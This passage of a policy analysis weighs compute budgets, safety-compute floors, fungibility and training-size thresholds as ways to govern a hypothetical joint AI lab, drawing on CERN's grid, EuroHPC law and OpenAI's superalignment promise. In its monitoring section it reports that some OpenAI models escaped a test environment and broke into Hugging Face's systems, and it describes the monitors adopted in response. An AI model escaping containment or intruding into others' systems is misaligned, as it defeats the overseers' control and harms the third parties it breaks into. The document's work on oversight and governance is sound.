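A ceiling on computing would need a complete count of what a program uses. Campana (2024) told CERN's experiments committee that the experiments themselves monitor what they use outside the grid, and that WLCG was still working on a consolidated view. That is good enough when extra computing is welcome. But if the council of the hypothetical lab allowed capabilities work 240 million GPU-hours and the program found 85% more elsewhere, as ATLAS did, the program would use about 444 million. To limit the total, the council would have to apply the ceiling to everything the program uses, including rented chips and time on members' national supercomputers.

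The lab would also have to allow for uneven demand for computing over the year. WLCG assumes that experiments use their processors at a steady rate from April to March. A training run needs all its chips at once, perhaps for two months, and the same program may need far fewer afterwards. A council that votes on computing hours for the year would have to either approve a schedule too or let management decide when to use them.

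Timing would be another difficulty. The review board approved the 2023 figures in March 2022. LHCb then had a vacuum accident at its detector, took much less data than planned and used only 38% of the tape that the scrutiny group had recommended for it. This wasted little money, because sites buy tape only as the experiments fill it. A lab that had bought GPUs for a cancelled project would already have paid for them, but it could move them to another program within days. The council could therefore set the number of chips well in advance, as the grid does, and divide the hours among programs much closer to the time.

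Pledges in physical units also depend on national budgets. When hardware prices rise, an agency has to find more money or supply less. CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre, reports that Spain's national funding for this computing fell from about €2.5 million a year in 2007 to €0.5 million in 2019, and that Spain's share of the grid fell from 5% to 3%. The passages of the memorandum that Bird quotes give the board no power to force a country to supply more.

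Politics can also make a pledge unreliable. The official figures count the Tier 1 centre at JINR, an international institute in Dubna, Russia, as pledged capacity, but CMS treats the centre's processors as a bonus and no longer keeps unique data there. ALICE has worried about losing capacity if CERN suspended its agreements with Russia and JINR. The grid can cope with such a loss because its machines are spread across many countries. A joint AI lab with a few large campuses would be much more exposed to the decisions of a single host state.

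### EuroHPC's gigafactories

EuroHPC is closer to a joint lab because its members share large supercomputers, which the EU, participating states and private members buy and support. In 2023, one of these machines, Vega in Slovenia, provided more than two-thirds of the time ATLAS received on supercomputers open to every kind of job.

In January 2026 EU governments extended the partnership to "AI gigafactories", sites big enough to develop very large AI models and run them for many users. Article 12b of *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) sets the rules. A consortium, which may include private companies, builds and operates each gigafactory. The EU may pay up to 17% of the capital cost of the computing infrastructure, and one or more participating states must at least match its payment. The consortium pays the remaining capital cost and all the running costs.

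The access time of the Union and the states is directly proportional to what they contribute. If the invented lab, with its 400 million usable GPU-hours a year, were a gigafactory and the public side paid the usual maximum, the division would be:

| Contributor | Share of capital cost | GPU-hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| The Union | 17% | 68 million |
| Participating states | 17% | 68 million |
| The consortium | 66% | 264 million |

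States may pay more than the Union does, in which case they get more of the hours.

Alternatively, the Union may buy a guaranteed amount of access time without paying for the hardware. The purchase can be worth up to the same 17% of the capital cost and must run for at least five years. If the computing infrastructure costs €3 billion, the Union could buy up to €510 million of time. At €2.50 per chip-hour, that would be 204 million hours, or about 41 million a year over five years. At €2, it would be 51 million a year. The Union would need to negotiate the price carefully, but it would not own chips that lose value as newer ones appear.

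If the Union does pay for hardware, it gets computing time in return, and EuroHPC owns the corresponding part of the machine for at least five years. If ownership then passes to the consortium, the consortium gives the Union more access time, equivalent to the hardware's remaining value.

### Who decides what the hours are for

EuroHPC's Governing Board sets the conditions for using the Union's computing hours, and can make special rules for projects that are strategic for the Union or concern security. The law itself gives free access to public bodies, to small companies for private innovation, and to industrial users for certain EU-funded research. It also requires part of the computing time to be reserved for EU-funded research and innovation projects, with guaranteed availability and priority in the queue, so these projects have a kind of compute floor.

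The board must also monitor how much of the Union's computing time each type of user gets, and correct the shares if they are significantly out of balance with demand. A joint AI lab could apply this rule to programs instead of types of user, so that the council would have to act if capabilities work took more than its share.

A decision on these conditions needs the Union's support and that of at least 55% of the participating EU member states, which must together have at least 65% of the group's population. Money determines how many hours a contributor gets, but paying more does not give a state more influence over the Union's hours. Votes do depend on contributions for a few questions about an individual gigafactory, such as a change of control, that a public body must approve. The founders of a joint lab could likewise separate the right to use the machine from the right to vote on its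 programs. That might make it easier to admit members with little money, although the largest payers would probably object.

States can also give the Union time on their own gigafactories and other EuroHPC machines. The donated hours go mainly to start-ups and small companies, but the Union may also offer time on its members' AI machines, free of charge, to European projects that develop open frontier AI models. EuroHPC chooses these projects through an open competition. This is perhaps the closest existing law comes to states granting compute to develop a frontier model. The hours do not count as an in-kind contribution to EuroHPC, whereas the *Blueprint* would give states rights in return for the compute they bring.

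For each gigafactory, an agreement between EuroHPC and the consortium sets out how to count access time and what quality of service the Union's users should get. The Court of Justice of the European Union has jurisdiction over disputes under the agreement. By 31 January each year, the organisation that hosts the machine must send the Governing Board an audit report and data on how users spent the Union's time in the previous financial year.

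An annual audit is frequent enough to show whether small companies got their fair share, but it would often come too late for a council that wanted to control large training runs. The hypothetical lab could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months, so a run started in January could finish ten months before the audit. The board must also monitor the shares and might find a problem sooner, but Article 12b sets no timetable for that monitoring.

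The board's conditions also apply only to the Union's hours, which are at most 68 million of the 400 million in the example unless states donate more. Each participating state has its own agreement on access and presumably decides how to use its own share. The consortium keeps up to 264 million hours, enough at 40% utilisation for a training run of about 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, and Article 12b does not limit the size of such a run. Founders of a joint lab who wanted a limit on run size would have to write it into their agreement and apply it to every hour on the machine.

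## Would compute budgets stop safety resources from being used for capabilities?

A council could guarantee the safety program 120 million GPU-hours and get little more safety research than it would have without the vote. Management may already have planned to give safety most of those hours, may find extra compute for capabilities elsewhere, or may count ordinary product work as safety. Economists who study foreign aid call this problem fungibility, the ease with which a resource given for one purpose ends up serving another.

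### What happens to earmarked aid

If a donor pays for a project that the government would have carried out anyway, the aid in effect finances whatever the government does with the money it saves, as Devarajan, Rajkumar and Swaroop explain in *What Does Aid to Africa Finance?* (1998). The donor can check every receipt and find nothing wrong, because the government is moving its own money.

Feyzioglu, Swaroop and Zhu (1998), in *A Panel Data Analysis of the Fungibility of Foreign Aid*, turned this idea into something they could measure. They imagine a government that buys education and defence and receives a grant for education. The government treats some fraction of the grant as its own money, and the larger the fraction, the more fungible the aid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government has €100 million, always splits its own money 60:40 between education and defence, and receives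 €20 million for education:

| Part of the grant that the government treats as its own money | Education | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | €80 million | €40 million |
| Half | €76 million | €44 million |
| All | €72 million | €48 million |

In the last case, education gains only €12 million from a €20 million grant, because the government cuts its own education spending from €60 million to €52 million.

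Feyzioglu and colleagues test which case a real country resembles by measuring how much a dollar of aid earmarked for education raises education spending. The aid is fully fungible if it raises that spending by no more than a dollar of general revenue would, and not fungible at all if it raises it by a whole dollar.

The study used yearly data from 1971 to 1990. In a sample of 38 developing countries, an extra dollar of aid raised total government spending by $0.33, and the rest went to tax relief. In a sample of 14 countries with more complete data, the increase was $0.95, so the estimate depends heavily on which countries are included. For those 14, the study also looked at cheap loans for particular sectors. Governments that borrowed for agriculture, education or energy cut their own spending in those sectors and used the money elsewhere. They spent the full amount as intended only when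 the loans were for transport and communication.

Later evidence is more favorable to earmarks. *Is Foreign Aid Fungible?* separates education and health aid that passes through the recipient government's budget from aid that does not. Combining the two makes governments seem to divert more aid than they do, because off-budget aid never appears in their recorded spending. Technical cooperation, such as advisers and training, makes up most of the aid to both sectors and is largely off-budget. It displaced little or none of the governments' own spending. The results for on-budget aid were less stable across statistical models.

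Taken together, the aid studies suggest that a safety floor would probably add some safety work, but less than its face value.

### A floor of 120 million hours

Suppose that without a floor, the managers of the invented lab would give 80 million of its 400 million GPU-hours to safety, 280 million to capabilities and 40 million to the reserve. A safety floor of 120 million would then move 40 million hours from capabilities to safety. The other 80 million hours under the floor would go to work that would have happened anyway. If the managers would have given safety 130 million hours, the floor would change nothing that year, though it might protect the safety program later, when the lab is in more of a hurry.

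Setting a minimum for the safety program's total compute works better than earmarking a donation for safety. If a member state gave the lab 40 million hours on a national supercomputer for safety, management could cut its own contribution from 80 million hours to 40 million. The program would still have 80 million hours in total, even though the member state's records would show that every donated hour had gone to safety.

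A minimum safety budget set in money would keep safety resources from being used for capabilities just as well as one set in compute. The only advantage of setting it in compute is that management cannot turn the hours into salaries or office space. But compute is easier to move between programs than almost anything else the lab has. The same chip can run a safety experiment in the morning and train the next model in the afternoon, while a researcher usually needs months to become useful in a new field.

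Extra compute is another way around the floor. Suppose a partner company contributes another 100 million chip-hours, all for capabilities. Safety still gets its 120 million, but its share of the lab's compute falls from 30% to 24%, and this breaks no rule. Management could do the same by buying the extra 100 million chip-hours, which would cost about €250 million at roughly €2.50 each.

The council could instead set the floor at 30% of all compute, wherever it comes from. Of the partner's 100 million hours, 30 million would then have to go to safety. If the partner insisted on using them all for capabilities, the lab would have to find another 43 million hours for safety. Some aid donors use a similar rule. Feyzioglu and colleagues found that each dollar of cheap loans raised government spending by $0.63 in the larger sample and $1.24 in the smaller one, more than a dollar of aid in general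 did. They think this is probably because some of these loans require the government to put in matching money.

A percentage guarantees fewer hours if the lab's total falls. If breakdowns reduced the lab's usable time to 300 million hours, 30% would be only 90 million. The council could avoid this by requiring 120 million hours or 30% of the total, whichever is greater.

A minimum for safety compute caps the compute available for capabilities only if the lab's total is fixed. If the lab can use only the 400 million hours that the council has approved, reserving at least 120 million for safety leaves at most 280 million for everything else. If management can add compute freely, a minimum set in hours does not limit capabilities, and a minimum of 30% of the total lets capabilities grow by seven hours for every three that safety gains.

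It is harder to know what the managers would have done without the floor. Aid donors often estimate this from a government's earlier budgets. Feyzioglu and colleagues explain that this method tends to fail because revenue changes a lot from year to year, donors coordinate badly, and some aid bypasses the budget. A joint lab could have all of these problems. Last year's safety hours are a poor guide to what managers would choose on a machine twice the size, and several states and companies may bring chips, some of which never appear in the lab's accounts. Asking the managers may not help either, because if the council always set the floor 50% above their plan, they would have a reason to submit a low plan.

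A safety floor therefore works only if:

- it is higher than what the managers would have chosen by themselves;
- the council counts all the compute that the lab uses;
- the work that the lab labels as safety really is safety work.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made a promise close to a compute floor in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on "superintelligence alignment", which means getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to do what people intend. The company dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

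The sentence has no yearly schedule. One of the people who spoke to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an article for Fortune, said the team never learned how to calculate the 20%, and listed several possible readings. For a lab with 400 million GPU-hours a year, they would mean:

| Reading of the promise | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
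| 20% every year | 80 million | 80 million | 320 million |
| 5% every year | 20 million | 20 million | 80 million |
| 1–2% for three years, then the rest | 4–8 million | 56–68 million | 80 million |

The promise also applied only to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount did not grow with the company. If a company's compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025, 20% of its starting compute is 5% of its total after one year and 1.25% after two.

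About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received close to 20% of the July 2023 total. Its compute came from the ordinary budget, which OpenAI revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra GPUs between revisions, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, less than a year after announcing it.

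Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. The sources disagreed about when the team's compute problems began. Five said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had lacked compute from the start. According to the sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win compute for the team. A vote by states would at least make the safety program less dependent on one executive's influence.

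In April 2026 Tech Brew summarised a New Yorker investigation that put the team's share at around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. The amount of compute in that share depends on OpenAI's total, which was growing quickly. It also depends on the age of the chips, which is another reason to set a floor in H100-equivalent hours.

OpenAI says it kept its commitment. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Schatz, five US senators asked Altman what steps OpenAI was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing to safety research or, if it was not doing so, what the percentage was. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to NDTV (2024). Altman added that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

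The original announcement partly supports this reading, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI dedicated the compute to superintelligence alignment, and described the new team's work as additional to the company's existing work on the safety of current products. If all safety work in the company counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could have met some of the promise with work it would have done anyway. And because the four years end in July 2027, it could have given almost nothing for three years and still said it was on schedule.

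OpenAI made this promise in compute, but using that unit did not ensure that the promise was kept. A council could close some of the gaps by specifying an amount and a period, such as 120 million H100-equivalent hours for safety between 1 January and 31 December, but it would still have to define what counts as safety.

### Which work counts as safety?

The plan behind OpenAI's promise was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. A system that could do alignment research at that level could probably do other AI research too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and points out that it could also be a safety or alignment researcher. A lab could reasonably record the compute hours spent on such a system under either its safety program or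 its capabilities program.

Safety and capabilities work overlap in smaller projects too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. When it trained them to remember better, they also stayed aligned for longer. Better memory for instructions is also a capability that any customer would want.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how far common measures of safety were distinct from measures of capability. They used a standard statistical method to find the single scale on which 26 chat models differed most across 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. This scale captured about 71% of the variation in scores, so they used each model's position on it as its capabilities score. They then compared the models' ranking by this score with their ranking on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% would mean the same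 ranking, and 0% would mean no relation. For the 21 models with known or estimated training compute, they also compared the safety rankings with the ranking by training compute, measured in FLOP.

| Alignment benchmark | Correlation with capabilities | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, in which language models grade answers to 80 questions | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Chatbot Arena, in which users vote for the better of two answers | 62.1% | 61.5% |

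The capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so MT-Bench was at least as closely correlated with the capabilities scale as one capabilities test typically was with another. A lab could have reported progress on "alignment" just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

The figures describe models from 2024 and earlier. Both benchmarks measure how much people, or language models imitating their taste, like an answer. People tend to prefer answers from smarter models, so a high correlation is not surprising. This does not mean that all safety research is capabilities research. Ren and colleagues mention methods that made models more robust without necessarily making them more capable in general, and they treat a correlation below 40% as low.

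A more recent assessment, *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), finds the same connection and is more optimistic about it. The paper, which describes itself as a set of intuitions, says that models have become more aligned on several measures as they have become more capable, but too slowly for the higher stakes. It argues that further progress needs ways to turn much more compute into honesty, monitoring and obedience to what users intend. If that is right, a safety floor is more useful than if alignment needed only a clever idea, and some of the work done under that floor will inevitably produce better models.

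How much this matters depends on why the council wants a floor. If it only wants the lab to do enough safety work, a project that makes models both safer and more capable is welcome. If it also wants to limit capabilities, such projects weaken the limit. Suppose 30 million of the 120 million safety hours go to projects like OpenAI's training on long tasks. The lab then spends 270 million hours on work that makes models more capable, although the council approved 240 million.

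### Does monitoring count?

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced closer monitoring of the company's strongest models after some of its models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The monitors check a model's written reasoning and internal state, and alert staff to anything suspicious. They use roughly 20% as much compute as the inference they monitor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026). OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors, so we can't use this figure to judge whether the company has kept its 2023 promise.

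If the invented lab spent 100 million of its capabilities hours on inference that needed such monitoring, the monitors would use another 20 million hours. Management could count those hours toward the safety program's floor of 120 million and meet it with only 100 million hours of research. The floor would then add only 20 million hours of research instead of the intended 40 million.

The council should probably count monitoring against the compute budget of whichever program it monitors, and keep the floor for research. Monitoring makes the lab safer and may sometimes be the best use of an extra hour of compute, but it needs more compute as the work being monitored grows. If it counted towards the floor, more capabilities work would leave less compute for safety research.

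The events of August 2026 also show how quickly managers can move compute towards safety. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, shifted resources towards safety. Altman said that "a lot of compute" had gone to both alignment research and the new monitoring systems, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. Managers can reverse a voluntary shift just as quickly. A floor would keep some of the compute on safety after the alarm had passed, although in a month like that one managers might well have exceeded the floor without being required to.

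### Checking the label

A council could ask a panel of experts to review each large project before it receives safety hours, much as CERN's scrutiny group reviews requests for computing. The panel's most useful question would be whether the capabilities program would have provided the compute anyway. This applies the aid economists' test to a single project, and it would exclude much work that is valuable for safety but has other sponsors in the lab.

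The panel would sometimes be wrong. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would be independent of capabilities, and they consider intuitive arguments an unreliable guide. They recommend reporting how each new safety benchmark correlates with capabilities. A lab could similarly test a model before and after a safety team changes it. If the model improved as much at mathematics and programming as at honesty, the panel could reclassify the hours. This would not work for projects that produce knowledge instead of a changed model, such as studies of how a model works inside.

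Many projects would still fall between the two programs, and the council would need a rule for them. If 90 million hours go to work that only improves safety, 30 million to shared work and 240 million to capabilities, the result depends on how the lab counts the shared hours:

| Rule for shared work | Counted towards the safety floor of 120 million | Counted towards the capabilities ceiling of 240 million |
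|---|---|---|
| It counts as safety | 120 million | 240 million |
| Half counts as safety, half as capabilities | 105 million | 255 million |
| It counts as capabilities | 90 million | 270 million |

Only the first rule lets the lab stay within its allocations, so managers would prefer it. The last rule is the safest for a council that wants to limit capabilities. It should not harm shared projects much, because they make models more useful and the capabilities program will usually support them. But it could push the safety team towards small, isolated projects and away from experiments on the most capable models, where serious problems may first appear. The council could reduce that risk by excluding only projects that change the lab's main models and letting safety researchers study those models as much as they like.

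Outside auditors could check whether the lab follows the rule, but they would need access to its projects and staff. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described a pilot that gives this kind of access to four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors have a secure environment on site and discussions with employees, with a procedure for disputes and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. They evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. Checking how a lab labels its compute would be a different task, but auditors could do it under similar conditions. They could sample large jobs from the machine's records, read the plans behind them and ask the researchers what the work was for.

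In a joint lab, the council should appoint the auditors, because management has an interest in the result. A lab may revise its compute budget every quarter, as OpenAI did, so a yearly audit would often come too late, as it would for large training runs.

A separate vote on any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP avoids much of this problem, because the vote is required whether the lab calls the model safety or capabilities work.

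## Can the size of a training run stand for its risk?

A council that votes on every model above 10^26 FLOP assumes that a larger training run is more likely to produce a dangerous model. Legislators make the same assumption when they set a compute threshold, a training size above which a law or agreement imposes duties. The assumption holds fairly well for models trained at about the same time with similar methods, but is much weaker for models trained years apart. It also doesn't account for what a lab does with a model after training.

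### Why regulators chose compute

Belfield agrees that it would be better for governments to base rules on what a model can do. But developers know the size of a run in advance, and may discover the model's abilities only after releasing it, by which time somebody could already have misused or stolen it. A compute threshold also exempts most of the industry. Belfield expects only a few companies to be able to do frontier runs in the coming years, each only once or twice a year.

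Size has been a useful guide to general ability too. When developers train the same kind of model on more compute and data, its prediction errors fall smoothly enough that they can forecast the average result of a large run from several small ones. Individual skills are harder to forecast. In the 2024 comparison by Ren and colleagues, the two alignment benchmarks had almost the same correlation with training compute as with capabilities, as we would expect if ranking the models by compute and by capabilities gave nearly the same order.

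California law sets criteria for a threshold, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page lists as part of the state's yearly review of its definitions. They include whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two, and would do well on the third in a joint lab whose members can read the machine's records. These three criteria don't cover how closely compute follows risk, although the review must also consider similar thresholds that other authorities use to manage catastrophic risk.

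### The thresholds in late 2026

The EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk was still 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. A model that passes it is only presumed to pose systemic risk. Maldonado writes in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that a developer can rebut this presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

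California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it begins a run in which it intends to use that much compute. Frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a model, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

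New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) now has the same definition and revenue tier as California's law. The governor signed the amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has enacted a third such law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and Maldonado reports that its definition matches California's.

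The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would also start at 10^26. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) describes additional duties for developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years, and further duties at $10 billion. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before a large training run, but the treaty proposals are stricter. Under Forethought's draft, member states could train a model of their own above 10^27 FLOP only with the joint project's approval. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that they were not teaching the model to automate AI research to any meaningful degree. The draft *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine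 Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training any model above 10^24 FLOP.

The last column of this table shows how long the invented lab's 50,000 H100s would need for a run of each size at 40% utilisation:

| Threshold | Where it applies | What happens above it | Time on the whole machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | MIRI's draft agreement | A ban | 14 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra duties, unless the developer successfully contests the presumption | 6 days |
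| 10^26 FLOP | California, New York and Illinois | Safety reporting, with more duties for large companies | 2 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | Forethought's draft treaty | Approval by the joint project | 19 months |

MIRI's draft also limits unmonitored sites to the equivalent of 16 H100s. At the same utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so the chip limit helps enforce the limit on training runs.

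A joint lab might fall outside some of these laws. New York exempts the Empire AI consortium, a group of universities that share a publicly funded computing centre in the state. A lab funded by its members could also fall below the revenue thresholds if their contributions don't count as revenue. A joint lab's founders would be wise to write their own threshold into the founding agreement.

### How fast does a FLOP ceiling loosen?

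Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted standard collections of text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, or fell almost threefold each year.

Suppose that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year and the council keeps its ceiling at 10^26 FLOP. After one year, a run at the ceiling produces a model that would have taken 3 × 10^26 FLOP when the ceiling was set. After two years, it produces one that would have taken 9 × 10^26. The council never voted to allow this second model, and the invented lab could not have built it when the ceiling was set, even by using all 400 million of its usable GPU-hours on a single run.

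Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 5 to 14 months. After two years, the ceiling could therefore allow a model that would have needed anywhere from 3.3 × 10^26 to 2.8 × 10^27 operations to train when the ceiling was set.

A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), makes it harder to apply one rate of efficiency gain to every lab. The researchers started from an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main innovations on small models and added estimates for the others, they could explain less than a hundredfold gain. Much of the rest came from changes that help more as models get larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this pattern continues, a lab that trains very large models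 will gain more from new methods than one that trains small ones.

A joint lab could measure how quickly its own training methods reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. Each year it could train a model to match the abilities of one that took 10^25 FLOP a year earlier. If 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP were enough, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of three. A run of that size would take about 2.3 million GPU-hours, or 1% of the hours allocated to capabilities, but finding the right size might take several runs.

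Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. This measures the price of getting answers from a model, such as the cost of each question on a science test, rather than the compute needed to train one. Better training is one reason for the fall, but cheaper chips and smaller models that imitate larger ones presumably contribute too. A council that mistook this for the fall in training compute would assume a 169-fold fall over two years instead of a 9-fold one, and would set its ceiling almost twenty times too low.

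### Would a cost limit track risk better?

AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) shows that California's earlier bill would at first have covered a newly trained model only if its training both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The two tests described roughly the same runs in 2024. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $105–210 million at the prices that Denain and Wu assume. But prices were falling. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected that the cost of such a run would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, according to *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on the bill.

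If the price falls steadily between those two figures, it drops by about 28% a year and passes $100 million after some 16 months. From then on, only the cost test would matter. By 2029 a developer could train with about 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP before the law applied. (The article puts the projected fall down to better hardware and better algorithms. Algorithms can't change the price of a fixed number of operations much, except by helping a job to use its chips more fully.)

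*Boiler Wrecks* also cites Claude 3.7, which Anthropic released in early 2025, as evidence that this had already happened. It reports that training took just under 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. These figures are hard to reconcile. At $40 million, a run of nearly 10^26 operations on H100s would have cost about 57 cents per GPU-hour, much less than the usual rental price. More efficient chips or 8-bit training could explain part of the gap, but the run may have been much smaller than 10^26 operations.

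From 2027 the bill would have let a state agency change the number of operations in its compute test, but the $100 million in its cost test could change only with consumer prices, which usually rise. Since a model had to meet both tests, lowering the compute threshold would have made no difference to any run that cost less than $100 million.

A council that limited training runs by cost would have the same problem. The next table compares two ceilings that the council never revises, one of 10^26 FLOP and the other of whatever 10^26 FLOP costs on the day it votes. For each ceiling, the table shows the largest permitted model, measured by the compute that model would have needed at the start. The figures assume that the compute needed to train a given model falls threefold each year and that the price of compute falls by 28% each year.

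| Years after the vote | Ceiling in FLOP | Ceiling in money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^27 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^27 | 7.1 × 10^27 |

Better training methods let a lab do more under either a compute ceiling or a money ceiling. Cheaper chips let it do more still under a money ceiling, because the same budget buys more compute. If a shortage made chips more expensive, the lab could do less under the money ceiling, for a reason unrelated to risk.

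Lawmakers have mostly stopped using cost to decide which models a law covers. According to Maldonado, the March 2026 amendments to New York's law removed its $100 million cost test. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act instead apply a financial test to the developer, which keeps the heaviest duties away from small companies. A Michigan bill relies on spending alone. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes the bill as applying once a developer spends at least $100 million a year and one of its models has cost $5 million or more. A council that oversees one lab has no small developers to exempt, so it has little reason to add a cost test to its compute ceiling.

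### What the training total misses

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of ability for little compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models, on tests of mathematics and programming. R1's base model uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek later reported that turning the base model into R1 took 147,000 GPU-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to train the base model.

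California and New York count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but this only helps if there is enough of it to push the total over the threshold. If the invented lab had trained a base model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then used 5% more for reinforcement learning, the total would have been about 9.5 × 10^25, still below the council's ceiling, even though the model might have become much better at hard problems. Evaluating the model again after each major stage of training would be more likely to show the change.

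A lab can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each question. Maldonado notes that much of the compute behind newer reasoning models goes into answering questions, and the training total doesn't include that compute. If a lab has its model attempt a problem 100 times and keeps the best answer, it uses 100 times as much inference compute, but the training total stays the same.

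*Boiler Wrecks* describes a similar gap in the American steamboat law of 1852, which capped boiler pressure but barely restricted how crews ran their boats and did not forbid racing. In 1871, Congress set up a central inspection service with authority to write safety rules. California has begun to address the use of AI models as well as their training. Large developers must assess the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally and send the state a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set.

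In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger model and gains some of its ability without most of the compute used to train the stronger model. New York's original law covered distilled models, but the amendments dropped this too. In the EU, the annex on counting compute in the Commission's guidelines leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. But Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) interprets the guidelines as including that compute when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model.

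For a joint lab, the danger of a distilled model depends on who made the model it was distilled from (its parent). If the council has already approved the parent, the distilled model will probably be no more capable, although its smaller size may make it easier to steal and cheaper to run in many copies. If the parent belongs to an outside company, the council may never have considered a model of that ability. A founding agreement could require an evaluation of any model that the lab distils from a stronger outside one, regardless of how much compute its training used.

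Some dangerous models may also be small because they do only one thing. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom of California warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, or more so. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general threshold of 10^26 operations but a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A council could also set a lower threshold for any other field in which it sees a particular danger.

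### A first filter or a false sense of security?

*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) concluded that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. One of Hooker's examples was Falcon 180B (2023), which the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed the following year. The published parameter and token counts imply that training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and about 7 × 10^23 for Llama, so the better model needed less than a fifth of the compute. Hooker preferred thresholds that change as new models appear, combined with other measures of risk.

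Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agreed that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They still considered it the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because regulators can measure it early and outsiders can check it. In their scheme, a model above the threshold goes on to evaluation, and the results help determine what safeguards it needs. Because the threshold only triggers an evaluation, it can be useful even if it fairly often flags models that turn out to be harmless.

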